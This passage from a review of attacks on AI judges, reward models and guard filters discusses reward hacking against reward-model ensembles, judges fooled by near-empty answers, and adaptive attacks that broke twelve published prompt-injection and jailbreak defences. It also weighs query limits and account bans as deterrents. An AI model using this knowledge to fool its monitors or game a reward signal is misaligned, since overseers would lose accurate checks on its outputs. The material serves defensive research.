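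The main problem is false alarms. For the four-word phrase that raises the overall quality score of replies, the reported precision and recall imply that the check catches 85% of attacked replies but also flags 23% of ordinary ones. If one reply in 100 were attacked, only about one flag in 28 would be correct. For summaries, the corresponding figures are 81% and 44%.

A short phrase is hard to detect this way because the formula averages over the whole text. Suppose a 60-token summary averages 3 per token, and an attacker adds five very unlikely tokens that average 10. The overall average rises only to about 3.5, which many ordinary summaries would exceed.

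Checking short stretches of text separately would expose odd phrases better, but it would still miss attacks written in ordinary English, such as a forged verdict on a phishing email or a refusal placed before harmful text. Raina and colleagues also acknowledge that an adaptive attack could get around the check, for example by searching only for phrases with probable wording, but they did not try such an attack.

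Another defence is to rewrite the text before judging it, which may break the attack. Raina and colleagues consider this unsuitable for judges of quality, since rewriting changes the style and fluency the judge is supposed to grade. They recommend comparing texts in pairs, which was much harder to attack than scoring them one at a time. But ranking 16 summaries this way takes 240 comparisons (every pair in both orders) instead of 16 scores.

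### Several judges together

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful texts, and a filter blocks any text that either of them flags. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same texts, the filter still misses 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. For a correlation ρ between their errors, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09 × ρ.

The correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured between three recent models, without any attack, would give about 6%.

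If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of harmless texts, a filter that flags a text when either judge does will wrongly flag nearly 10% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors coincide. Judges that make different errors therefore give the most protection but also cause the most false alarms.

These figures describe texts that nobody selected to fool the judges. An attacker can search directly for the 1% that both judges miss, so the benefit of a second judge depends on how much harder this search is than finding a text that fools one judge.

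For reward models, the simplest combination averages the scores. A more cautious one also subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation:

mean − λ × standard deviation.

Suppose one reward model gives an answer a score of 4 and another gives it −2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so with λ = 1 the combined score is 1 − 3 = −2. If both models wrongly give an answer a 4, the combined score is 4. The formula penalises errors that only one model makes, but not errors they share.

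Bukharin and colleagues write that early studies, including Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that such combinations slow the exploitation of errors during training but do not prevent it. In their own experiments, the hardened reward model gave more stable training than either combination, and the resulting language model was at least as good. They suggest that subtracting the standard deviation may add noise, because small disagreements between reward models carry almost no information about an answer's quality. These tests were adaptive in that training optimises against the combined score, but nobody deliberately searched for bad answers that both models overrate.

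### Larger judges and judges that reason

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, neither accuracy nor size reliably predicted resistance to near-empty answers. The retrained 7B model and Multi-sub RM accepted fewer such answers than any of the larger general models, so training on the task mattered more than size, at least for this weakness. In Li and colleagues' 2026 phishing test, however, accuracy and robustness coincided, and the GLM judges led on both.

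Zhao and colleagues also prompted four judges to reason step by step before answering, and took the majority verdict of five attempts. The table shows how many near-empty answers the judges accepted. The overall averages for the Llama models are calculated from the study's results for each set.

| Judge | All sets, direct answer | All sets, reasoning and vote | School arithmetic, direct answer | School arithmetic, reasoning and vote |
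|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 69% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 42% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 87.6% |

When asked for reasoning, three of the four judges improved on average, but three also got worse on arithmetic, and Qwen2.5-7B got much worse. Asking for reasoning may encourage a judge to solve the question itself and overlook the response. Zhao and colleagues suspect the largest models do this even when they aren't asked to reason.

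The majority vote may also have contributed. If a judge accepts a bad answer in 60% of attempts, a majority of five independent attempts accepts it 68% of the time. If it accepts the answer in 40% of attempts, the majority does so only 32% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that the judge makes less than half the time and increases those it makes more often. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects. The combination requires five written explanations per verdict, and the experiment showed that it is still an unreliable defence.

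OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the lowest average among the general models in the main test. But it differs from the others in many ways besides reasoning, and newer judges may behave differently.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted automated attack searches to the defences and ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic scoring. The attacks broke all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% against ten of them.

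| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| Separate filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks based on a hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
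| Checks based on a hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

The rates can't be compared across all the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used the tests from each defence's original paper. The four filters are the most similar to guard models. Meta's PromptGuard, possibly a different version, had stopped nearly all of the word changes in Hackett and colleagues' test, which shows how much the choice of attack can matter.

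The search against the filters could see each filter's confidence score, so hiding the score would give the attacker less information. That would probably not be enough, because human attackers with limited feedback also succeeded. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Hundreds of people make many more varied attempts than one search, but even so, a defence may survive an automated attack and still fail against people.

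Lowering the filters' thresholds to catch more of the successful injections would make them flag legitimate messages too, because many of these injections read like ordinary office instructions. Using several filters together did not stop the attacks.

The three defences trained on attacks are particularly relevant to the retrained judges. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time when they came from a fixed set and 96% of the time when they were adapted. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on images showed that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack in that search. Adv-RM does a limited version of this in its two rounds, but Zhao and colleagues and Lv and colleagues each trained on a set prepared in advance, so their high robustness figures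 are weak evidence of how their judges would do against an adaptive attacker. Judges that learned from the same attacks may also share the weaknesses that remain.

### Can an imperfect judge be good enough?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not study the resources each attack needed. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but not that most attackers would find it worth the effort. They describe filters as useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

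Defenders can therefore reply that a judge only has to make attacks too slow, expensive or risky. Query limits can matter a great deal. GCG, for example, needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find one 20-token string, and no ordinary user would send that many. Banning accounts makes attacks harder still. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter and the operator bans an account after 20 flagged attempts, an attacker would need about 50 accounts on average for one success.

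False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. A harmless user who sends 100 messages a day through a filter that wrongly flags 5% of them would reach 20 flags in four days. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05%, as in the final design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reaching 20 would take more than a year. Reducing false alarms can therefore improve security even if the filter catches no more attacks, because the operator can act on repeated flags.

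Limits and bans do much less against someone who prepares the attack offline or copies a universal attack shared by someone else. Bans also depend on the attacker having an account, but in a prompt injection the malicious text may arrive in an email or on a web page, and the account belongs to the victim. When a reward model guides training, the search for outputs that fool it is part of the developer's own algorithm, so there is nobody to ban. The developer can only limit how far the search goes, by stopping early or penalising drift, and keep checking the results with people or a judge not used in training.
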